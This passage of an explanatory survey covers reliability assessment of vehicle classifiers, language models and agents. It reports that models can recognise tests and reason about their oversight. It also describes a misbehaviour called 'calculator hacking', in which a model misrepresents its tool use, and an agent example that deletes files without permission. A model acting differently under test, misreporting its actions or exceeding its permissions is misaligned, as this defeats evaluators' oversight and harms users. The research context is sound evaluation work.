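A pmi per video frame can be a very poor guide to how often a vehicle misreads a sign. Suppose a sign is in view for three seconds, the camera takes 20 frames a second, and the classifier mislabels 1% of frames. The share of signs that cause a failure still depends on how the errors cluster and how the vehicle responds to them.

| | Vehicle reacts to any wrong frame | Vehicle follows the majority of the 60 frames |
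|---|---|---|
| Errors independent between frames | 45% | practically 0% |
| All frames of a sign right or all wrong | 1% | 1% |

Tracking software that combines frames can therefore remove nearly all the scattered errors, but none that last the whole time the sign is in view, as errors caused by snow on the sign are likely to. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by counting one input per object, the frame in which it first becomes large enough in the picture. These frames are much closer to independent, and a fault tree can use their failure rate directly.

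A fallback can also keep errors from causing harm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a car in which a checker examines each manoeuvre that the main software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. When the checker intervenes, the car can switch to a simpler, safer mode. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the checker fails four times, twice by missing a danger and twice by intervening needlessly.

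The outcome of a journey doesn't reveal all these failures. If the car brakes and no crash follows, braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulation that could be wrong. The log also needs to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad show that a log without types can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be conservative.

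### Miles, scenarios and simulators

Testing whole cars on the road avoids the need to combine estimates for separate components, but it takes a lot of driving. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years, during which the developer would almost certainly change the software many times.

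Manufacturers therefore prefer scenario-based testing, in which they deliberately set up dangerous situations, often in simulation. A logical scenario, such as "another car cuts in", specifies a range of speeds and distances, and each concrete test uses particular values from that range. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that testers following current practice can't tell when to stop testing or how much risk remains. Covering every logical scenario shows which situations the tester tried, but not how often drivers meet them.

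Scenario testing is not always better at finding faults. Zhao and colleagues consider a fault that affects only one of $n$ logical scenarios, and a tester who gives each scenario the same number of tests. If the tests within that scenario are equally good at revealing the fault, scenario testing does better when the scenario makes up less than $1/n$ of driving. With 100 scenarios, one that makes up 0.1% of driving gets ten times as many tests as it would in road testing, while one that makes up 10% gets a tenth as many.

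Simulated test results also need to be checked against results from real roads. In another of their examples, a car has near-misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor requires 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The calculated confidence is only 83%, rising to 91% after another 2,000 simulated runs and to just over 95% with an improved simulator. A further 50,000 runs then put the near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

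That narrow range describes the simulator's failure rate. The 500 road scenarios are consistent with any failure rate from about 2% to 5.4%, and more simulation doesn't narrow that range. The check is even weaker for rare failures. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the road sample would probably contain no failures, so a simulator that never produced one would still pass the check. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and also want evidence about the simulator's physics and development.

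### What standards and laws require

Dong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components. Road vehicles now have more guidance, which Salako and Muhammad summarize:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how well people could control it, and exposure, which is a coarse measure of how often the situation occurs. The ratings determine how rigorous development and checking must be.
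- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's abilities are insufficient.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI in vehicles.
- UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims about autonomous systems.

Their summary gives no maximum failure probability for a classifier under a stated operational profile. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 comes closer, because its strictest level for functions that act only on demand corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at the strictest level, while noting that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

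Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 10 will require test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the system's intended setting. Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Together these articles come fairly close to requiring a pmi, but neither specifies a confidence bound or the share of each kind of input. A provider could therefore test on equal numbers of good examples from every class and declare an accuracy that is unlikely to match what users experience. Road vehicles mostly come under separate EU approval rules.

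### What ends a claim

A reliability claim applies to one system, one operational profile and one definition of failure. Zhao notes that a change in software, hardware, configuration or environment can invalidate it. However, the developer rarely has to discard everything.

| What changed | What remains useful | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Labelled images that played no part in retraining | Run the new model on them and count its failures |
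| The camera | Knowledge of which scenes are common | Take and label new pictures |
| The mix of known conditions | The failure rate in each condition | Reweight the rates to the new shares |
| A new condition appears | Results for the old conditions | Sample and label the new one |
| The definition of failure | Stored images and the model's answers | Judge the answers again |

Reusing test images after they have been used for repair can make the new pmi estimate too low. Suppose a test on 10,000 operational images finds 40 failures, and the developer adds those 40 to the training data. If the new model gets them right and makes no new mistakes on the rest, repeating the test gives no failures. But a model that had only memorized the 40 images would achieve the same score while its pmi stayed at 0.004. The test images were a sample of everything users might send, but after the repair they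 no longer represent the inputs on which the model fails.

Using the same images to choose between models causes a milder version of this problem, even if the developer never trains on them. Suppose 20 retrained versions all have a pmi of 0.004 and make independent mistakes. Each would fail on an average of 40 images in 10,000, but the best of the 20 would typically fail on fewer than 30. The developer can avoid both problems by splitting the sample at random before looking at any results and using one part only for the final assessment.

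### What older evidence can still support

An earlier estimate can reduce the labelling needed to assess a new version. When two classifiers give the same answer to an image, they are both right or both wrong, so their failure rates can differ only because of images on which they disagree. Suppose the old classifier has an estimated pmi of 0.4%, and the two versions disagree on 60 of 10,000 fresh operational images. People label only those 60. The new version is right and the old one wrong on 35, the reverse is true on 15, and both are wrong on 10. The new version fails on 20 fewer images in 10,000, which puts its pmi at about 0.2%. The difference has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, and any error in the old estimate carries over in full to the new one.

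A good record can also justify some initial confidence in a replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a conservative Bayesian method for using an old system's history to assess a similar one that is thought to be better, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They point out that engineers have long argued this way about mechanical equipment, and that this is harder to do with software.

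A simplified calculation shows how much such a record might reduce testing. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old classifier's pmi is at most 0.0001, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 85% sure that the new pmi is at most 0.0001, since the two doubts add up to at most 15%. Under the worst prior consistent with this belief, about 1,340 fresh tests without a failure give 95% confidence in a pmi below 0.001, fewer than half the 2,995 needed without a prior. If the assessor is only 60% sure that the new classifier is no worse, the number rises to about 3,050, so the old record no longer reduces the testing needed.

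The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the belief that the new version is no worse, which is hard to justify for a neural network because retraining can change its answers on any input. The results of earlier rounds of retraining would be relevant evidence. A developer can also limit the damage from a mistaken belief by releasing the new version in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme of this kind by Peter Bishop and colleagues, in which safe operation at one stage of deployment provides evidence for the next.

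### Monitoring and reassessment

A classifier's operating conditions can change even if the developer changes nothing. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, proposed a cycle for detecting this without constant labelling. A pseudo-oracle, a program that predicts whether each of the classifier's answers is right, estimates accuracy from unlabelled inputs. If the estimate falls too low, people label a sample chosen by DeepEST, and the developer retrains the classifier on it.

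They tested the cycle on handwritten digits, with 1,000 new images in each of eight rounds. From the fourth round on, they swapped the correct labels of 2 and 7. They call this label shift, but it was really a change of oracle, because the correct answer for the same image changed and class proportions hardly mattered. Two pseudo-oracles, SelfChecker and DNN-OS, monitored separate runs. Both use the classifier's internal outputs, and DNN-OS also uses rules about the application. They labelled 500 images whenever the estimated accuracy fell below 80%, or more than 5 points below the accuracy measured before release.

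| Round | True accuracy, SelfChecker run | SelfChecker's estimate | True accuracy, DNN-OS run | DNN-OS's estimate | Estimate from 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 82.5% | not triggered |
| 4 | 70.0% | 86.8% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 86.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 70.7% | 86.6% | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 69.5% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 85.0% | not triggered |

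SelfChecker did not detect the change, because the images looked the same as before and the classifier processed them the same way. DNN-OS detected it immediately, using a rule about which form each digit came from. Guerriero and colleagues assumed that users enter 1, 4 and 7 on one form, 2 and 5 on another, and the remaining digits on a third. After the swap, the classifier kept outputting "2" on the form that accepts only 1, 4 and 7. If they had swapped 1 and 7 instead, this rule would have missed the change, because the same form accepts both digits.

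Accuracy recovered fully only in round 7, when they trained the classifier on just the 1,500 images labelled since the swap. The training data in the previous two rounds also included old images, whose labels for 2 and 7 were now wrong, and this probably held accuracy back. After a change of oracle, old labelled data can make a classifier worse until someone corrects the labels.

A monitor like this can detect a fall of 16 percentage points, but a claim of high reliability can become false after a much smaller drop. If the pmi rises from 0.001 to 0.002, accuracy drops by only 0.1 points, which is far less than the 2 to 6 points by which the DNN-OS estimates were off. Labelling 1,000 random images a month would not help much, since the expected number of failures would rise only from one to two.

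Watching the inputs is more practical for a very reliable classifier, because a few thousand unlabelled inputs can show that the share of snowy signs has doubled well before enough failures accumulate to reveal the effect. The developer can decide in advance how far each category's share may move before the bound no longer holds, and reassess when one crosses its limit. Watching the inputs doesn't detect a new definition of failure or a new kind of input that the categories don't distinguish. Having people regularly label a small random sample can catch the larger of these changes, and an expiry date on the claim ensures that someone eventually checks for the rest.

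## Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that generates text in response to other text. The same model can answer questions, write code and summarize documents, so its outputs don't fit a fixed list of labels. The probability of failure on demand still applies if the assessor defines what counts as a demand and as a failure. A demand might be one request for a translation service, but a whole conversation makes more sense for customer support, because customers care more about whether their problem is solved than about any single reply.

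The operational profile has to cover more than the topic of each request. Zhao includes the user's intent, language and expertise, the earlier conversation, and the documents the service retrieves. Two customers can both type "cancel it" and need different answers because of what they wrote before.

### Answers that vary between runs

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from probabilities it has computed, so one request can succeed today and fail tomorrow. The indicator $I(x)$ therefore becomes a probability $f(x)$, the chance that the model fails on request $x$:

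$$\lambda = \sum_x Op(x)\, f(x)$$

A tester can estimate $\lambda$ by drawing requests from the profile and judging one answer to each. Repeating a request adds less information than drawing a new one. Suppose 10% of requests fail half the time and the others never fail, so $\lambda$ is 0.05. If the tester can judge 1,000 answers, the estimate from 100 requests sent ten times each has about five times the variance of the estimate from 1,000 different requests sent once. Repeats are still useful for finding which requests get unstable answers.

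### Graded failures and judges that make mistakes

An awkward phrase matters less than wrong billing advice, so an assessor can again make a separate claim for each level of severity. What counts as a failure also depends on the user. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, declines 12% and gets 8% wrong. Someone who can ask a colleague instead might count only the wrong answers as failures, or 8%, while someone with nobody else to ask would also count the declined questions, for a total of 20%.

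Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues that separated correct, avoidant and incorrect answers in this way. Models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and more often gave wrong answers that seemed plausible. Human participants overlooked some of these errors.

People can't read millions of conversations, so assessors often use a second language model as the judge. Such judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its similarity to their own output. Agreement between two judges doesn't rule out a bias that both share. Experts therefore need to check a random sample of verdicts, including verdicts of success. They need a sample from each important group of requests, because a judge that works well in English may miss many failures in Turkish.

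### HIP-LLM and its hierarchy of tasks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability) to estimate the reliability of a language model under a stated profile. It divides the model's use into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science.

Suppose the model passes $C$ of $N$ tests in a subdomain, and $\theta$ is its unknown success probability there. HIP-LLM gives $\theta$ a beta prior with average $\mu$ and strength $\nu$, which all subdomains in the same domain share. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ were known, the expected success probability after the tests would be

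$$E[\theta] = \frac{C + \mu\nu}{N + \nu}$$

The prior has the weight of $\nu$ extra tests. With $\mu = 0.85$ and $\nu = 50$, a model that passes 6 of 10 tests gets an estimate of 0.81, while one that passes 600 of 1,000 gets 0.61. The estimate for a subdomain with few tests therefore draws heavily on results from neighbouring subdomains, which helps only if the model does about equally well on all of them and is otherwise misleading.

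HIP-LLM estimates $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the tests, starting from a prior for each. Because assessors rarely know which priors to choose, it repeats the calculation for a set of priors and reports the range of results, much as the imprecise Dirichlet model does for shares of use. A poorly chosen set can include beliefs the assessor doesn't hold. In one example, an assessor believes that average reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into beta priors with a first parameter from 8 to 18 and a second from 2 to 4. But parameters of 8 and 4 give an average of 0.67, which is much more pessimistic than the assessor's stated belief.

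The final step weights the subdomains by their shares of use. If $w_j$ is the share of subdomain $j$ among all tasks, the probability of completing the next $n$ tasks without a failure is

$$R(n) = \Big(\sum_j w_j\, \theta_j\Big)^n$$

This assumes that the tasks are independent, which is reasonable if each one starts in a new session with no memory of the others.

The choice of shares can matter a lot. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried three mixes of the two tests. The table shows the raw scores weighted by those mixes, without a prior.

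| Share of RACE-H | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, next ten tasks | Sonnet 4.5, next task | Sonnet 4.5, next ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 26% | 89.4% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 4% | 86.9% | 25% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% | 19% |

All three mixes were illustrative, since nobody had measured how often users send each kind of question. GPT-4o's 55.2% on RACE-H is also open to doubt, because it is the lowest of the four models' scores, yet the paper's description of the fitted results ranks GPT-4o second.

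Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also tested HIP-LLM on artificial data with a known reliability of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain and the correct profile, its central estimates were 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points off, about as accurate as those of three simpler methods. With ten times as much data, its reported central estimates lie below its 90% interval. A correct calculation can't produce this, so those results must contain an error.

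### Reliability for a particular group of users

Suppose half of GPT-4o's users send only questions like those in BoolQ, and the other half only questions like those in RACE-H. A user in the first group has a 39% chance of ten correct answers in a row, and a user in the second has a 0.3% chance. The formula for $R(n)$ gives 4%, because it assumes everyone sends a mixture of both.

Zhao argues that reliability is therefore a property of a model and a user population together. He proposes a profile with two levels. The first, $P_u(d)$, is how often users in population $u$ bring task $d$. The second, $K_u(x \mid d)$, is how often they express that task as the particular input $x$, which includes its wording, format and language. The failure probability for that population is then

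$$\lambda_u = \sum_d P_u(d) \sum_x K_u(x \mid d)\, f(x)$$

For example, a support service might fail on 1% of refund requests in standard English and 9% of those that mix two languages. It would then fail on 1.4% of refund requests in a city where 5% of them mix languages and 5.8% in a city where 60% do, even if customers in both cities ask for refunds equally often.

The inner sum is one minus local probabilistic robustness, applied to wording instead of pixels. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The result doesn't show how often users write in the formats that lower accuracy. If the test requests come from a random sample of real users, their wording is already representative, and an assessor who also adjusts for wording counts it twice.

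Zhao presents all this as a research agenda, and nobody has validated the combined framework.

### When earlier turns affect later ones

Long conversations violate HIP-LLM's assumption that tasks are independent, because something the model wrongly assumes early in a coding session can spoil every later answer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to check how much memory matters by raising the assumed BoolQ accuracy from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%. This changes the model's average success rate but doesn't test the effect of clustered failures.

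Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, represent clustering with a hidden Markov model. It assumes that a session is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own success probability, and after every task the session may move to another state. If $A_{s,s'}$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the probability of $n$ successes in a row from state $s$ is

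$$R_s(n) = \theta_s \sum_{s'} A_{s,s'}\, R_{s'}(n-1), \qquad R_s(0) = 1$$

Suppose a session has a good state, in which 98% of tasks succeed, and a bad state, in which 60% do. After each task, a good session turns bad with probability 0.05, and a bad one recovers with probability 0.20. Over a long session, 90.4% of tasks succeed.

| Situation | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|
| Session in the good state | 60% |
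| Session in the bad state | 16% |
| Random point in a long session | 51% |
| Independent tasks with the same average | 36% |

Clustering makes a long run of successes more likely here because the failures bunch together. But it also makes the average harder to estimate, as with images from the same car. In this example, 1,000 consecutive tasks give about as much information about the average as 385 independent ones.

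In the experiments, each domain's benchmark questions ran in one continuous conversation. Allowing more than one hidden state improved predictions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on reasoning and for GPT-5.2 on coding. The questions followed the benchmarks' order, which doesn't represent real sessions. A hidden state can also reflect a run of hard questions in the dataset. Before attributing the pattern to memory, a tester should run the same questions in the same order, each in a fresh session, and see whether the pattern disappears.

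### Forecasts from replayed conversations

A developer with an older model in service already has a sample of what users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such a sample to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave:

1. Draw recent ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
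2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another language model to grade each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.
4. Treat the share of bad replies as the forecast, and compare it with the same grader's results on real conversations after release.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the replay method with prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, a form of debug testing. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. This supports the older argument from conventional software that tests chosen to provoke failures are a poor guide to how often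 users will meet those failures.

Replay did less well against an even simpler forecast, which assumes that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but a developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. Changes in what users sent would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error.

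The comparison uses the same grader before and after release, so a failure that the grader always misses would not show up as a forecasting error. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. Because replay stops after one reply, it doesn't capture how users would respond to the new model, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns.

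Outside researchers don't have these logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, those forecasts differed from the observed rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An old public sample can therefore give a rough idea of common failures, at least for a chat service similar to the one that produced it.

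### Models that distinguish tests from use

Even a perfect sample of requests can give a misleading failure rate if something else about the test lets the model recognize it and behave differently. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the requests it classifies as tests and 2% of the others. If it classifies 99% of test requests and 5% of real ones as tests, the tester measures a failure rate of about 0.12%, while users experience a rate of about 1.9%.

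To measure how easily GPT-5.2 can tell tests from ordinary use, Williams and colleagues gave records of its behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its answers.

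A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily act on that recognition, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how people were overseeing it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of two groups of tests for deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour. Subject matter may explain part of this gap, because such tests often involve rules and oversight, while most users ask about other things. On all their measures, replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones, which is a strong reason to prefer replayed conversations for estimating rates. Newer models may differ from GPT-5.2.

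### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Replay usually misses failures that are rare relative to the sample size. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to overcome this by estimating the failure probability $f(x)$ for each test request and extrapolating from the highest values. This can work because a request may have a measurable chance of failure even if the model hasn't yet failed on it.

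Suppose a tester estimates $f(x)$ for 10,000 requests and finds that requests become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in failure probability. The last row extends this pattern.

| Failure probability above | Share of requests | Number among 10,000 tests | Number among 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
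| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | probably none | 100 |

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, describes when such patterns tend to continue. If $s(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a failure probability above $\tau$, the chance that $n$ independent requests include at least one such request is $1 - (1 - s(\tau))^n$. For the last row and 100,000 requests, this is 63%.

The forecast is accurate only if the pattern continues where the tester has no data. It would be far too high if no request had a failure probability above 0.02, and far too low if users discovered a new kind of request on which the model usually fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests building the test set from past use or a small trial release, and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecast.

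*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same theory to 309 harmful requests, each with 25 paraphrases. It randomly assigns 30% of the 7,725 requests to a test set and uses the rest to represent future use. If the split ignores which paraphrases belong together, nearly every "future" request has a paraphrase in the test set. Success would then show that the method can predict risk for new wordings, which is easier than predicting it for new kinds of request.

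### Missions and side effects

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, sending emails or making payments. One job may take hundreds of steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the job, 82% of jobs succeed. But agents can sometimes correct their own errors, and a single step can do damage that later steps cannot repair. Zhao therefore suggests making the whole mission the unit of assessment, with explicit rules for when it ends and what the tester resets before the next one.

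An agent's final answer doesn't reveal every failure. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 950 of 1,000 missions, but in 30 of those it also deletes a file without permission. The failure rate is 5% if the tester counts only missed goals, and 8% if the deletions count too. To detect such side effects, the tester has to compare files, accounts and sent messages before and after each mission. If the damage remains, the next mission starts in a worse environment, so the two outcomes are no longer independent.

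An agent's profile has to include the state of its environment, its permissions and the availability of its tools, as well as the tasks users set. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, propose recording much of this for each installed agent. The record covers how independently the agent acts, where it may operate, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. These four elements set limits but don't give the frequency of each kind of mission, so the record is not an operational profile, despite its name. Failing a minimum safety requirement blocks approval, however good the agent's average performance, and a new model, tool or access right can void the reliability claim.

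Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model then had to pick the real ending of a session over the simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. This is encouraging, but a simulation that looks real could still give the wrong response at a critical step.

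### Whether more agents are more reliable

Developers sometimes give the same task to several agents and take a majority vote. Tunctürk and colleagues built on HIP-LLM to test whether this helps. They estimate each agent's failure probability, then combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some events change the probability of others. If $\Phi$ is the probability that at least two of three agents fail, and $v$ is the probability that the voting software itself fails, the system fails with probability

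$$\theta_{\text{system}} = v + (1-v)\,\Phi$$

So the system can never be more reliable than its voting software, however many agents it has.

Their case study was the hazard-statement task, in which the models read a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website. They ran three models ten times on each of nine chemicals and counted an answer as correct only if the whole set of statements matched. The last column uses a profile they chose themselves, in which 20% of requests concern chemicals with one statement and 80% concern chemicals with several.

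| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three agents | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, fitted to the voted answers | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

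Voting protected the system against its worst agent, but did not clearly beat its best one. The arithmetic explains why. If the best agent fails with probability $a$ and the others with probabilities $b$ and $c$, all independently, a perfect vote improves on the best agent only if

$$a > \frac{bc}{1 - b - c + 2bc}$$

Given the observed rates for Gemini and Qwen on chemicals with several statements, voting would help only if GPT-5-mini failed more than 7.8% of the time, and it never failed. Voting works much better with agents of similar quality. If three agents each failed independently on 10% of requests, their vote would fail on 2.8%. If half of each agent's failures came from a cause shared by all three, such as a misleading prompt, the vote would fail on 5.8%.

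The ranges in the table reflect different priors and leave out sampling error. They also treat ten runs on one chemical as ten independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each chemical once, the ranges became 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote, so nine chemicals are too few to tell which is better.

The vote failed only once, in a situation that their network left out. Gemini's answer was missing because of a server error, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and one of them missed a hazard statement. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend testing the rule that combines the answers like any other component, including what it does when an agent is unavailable.
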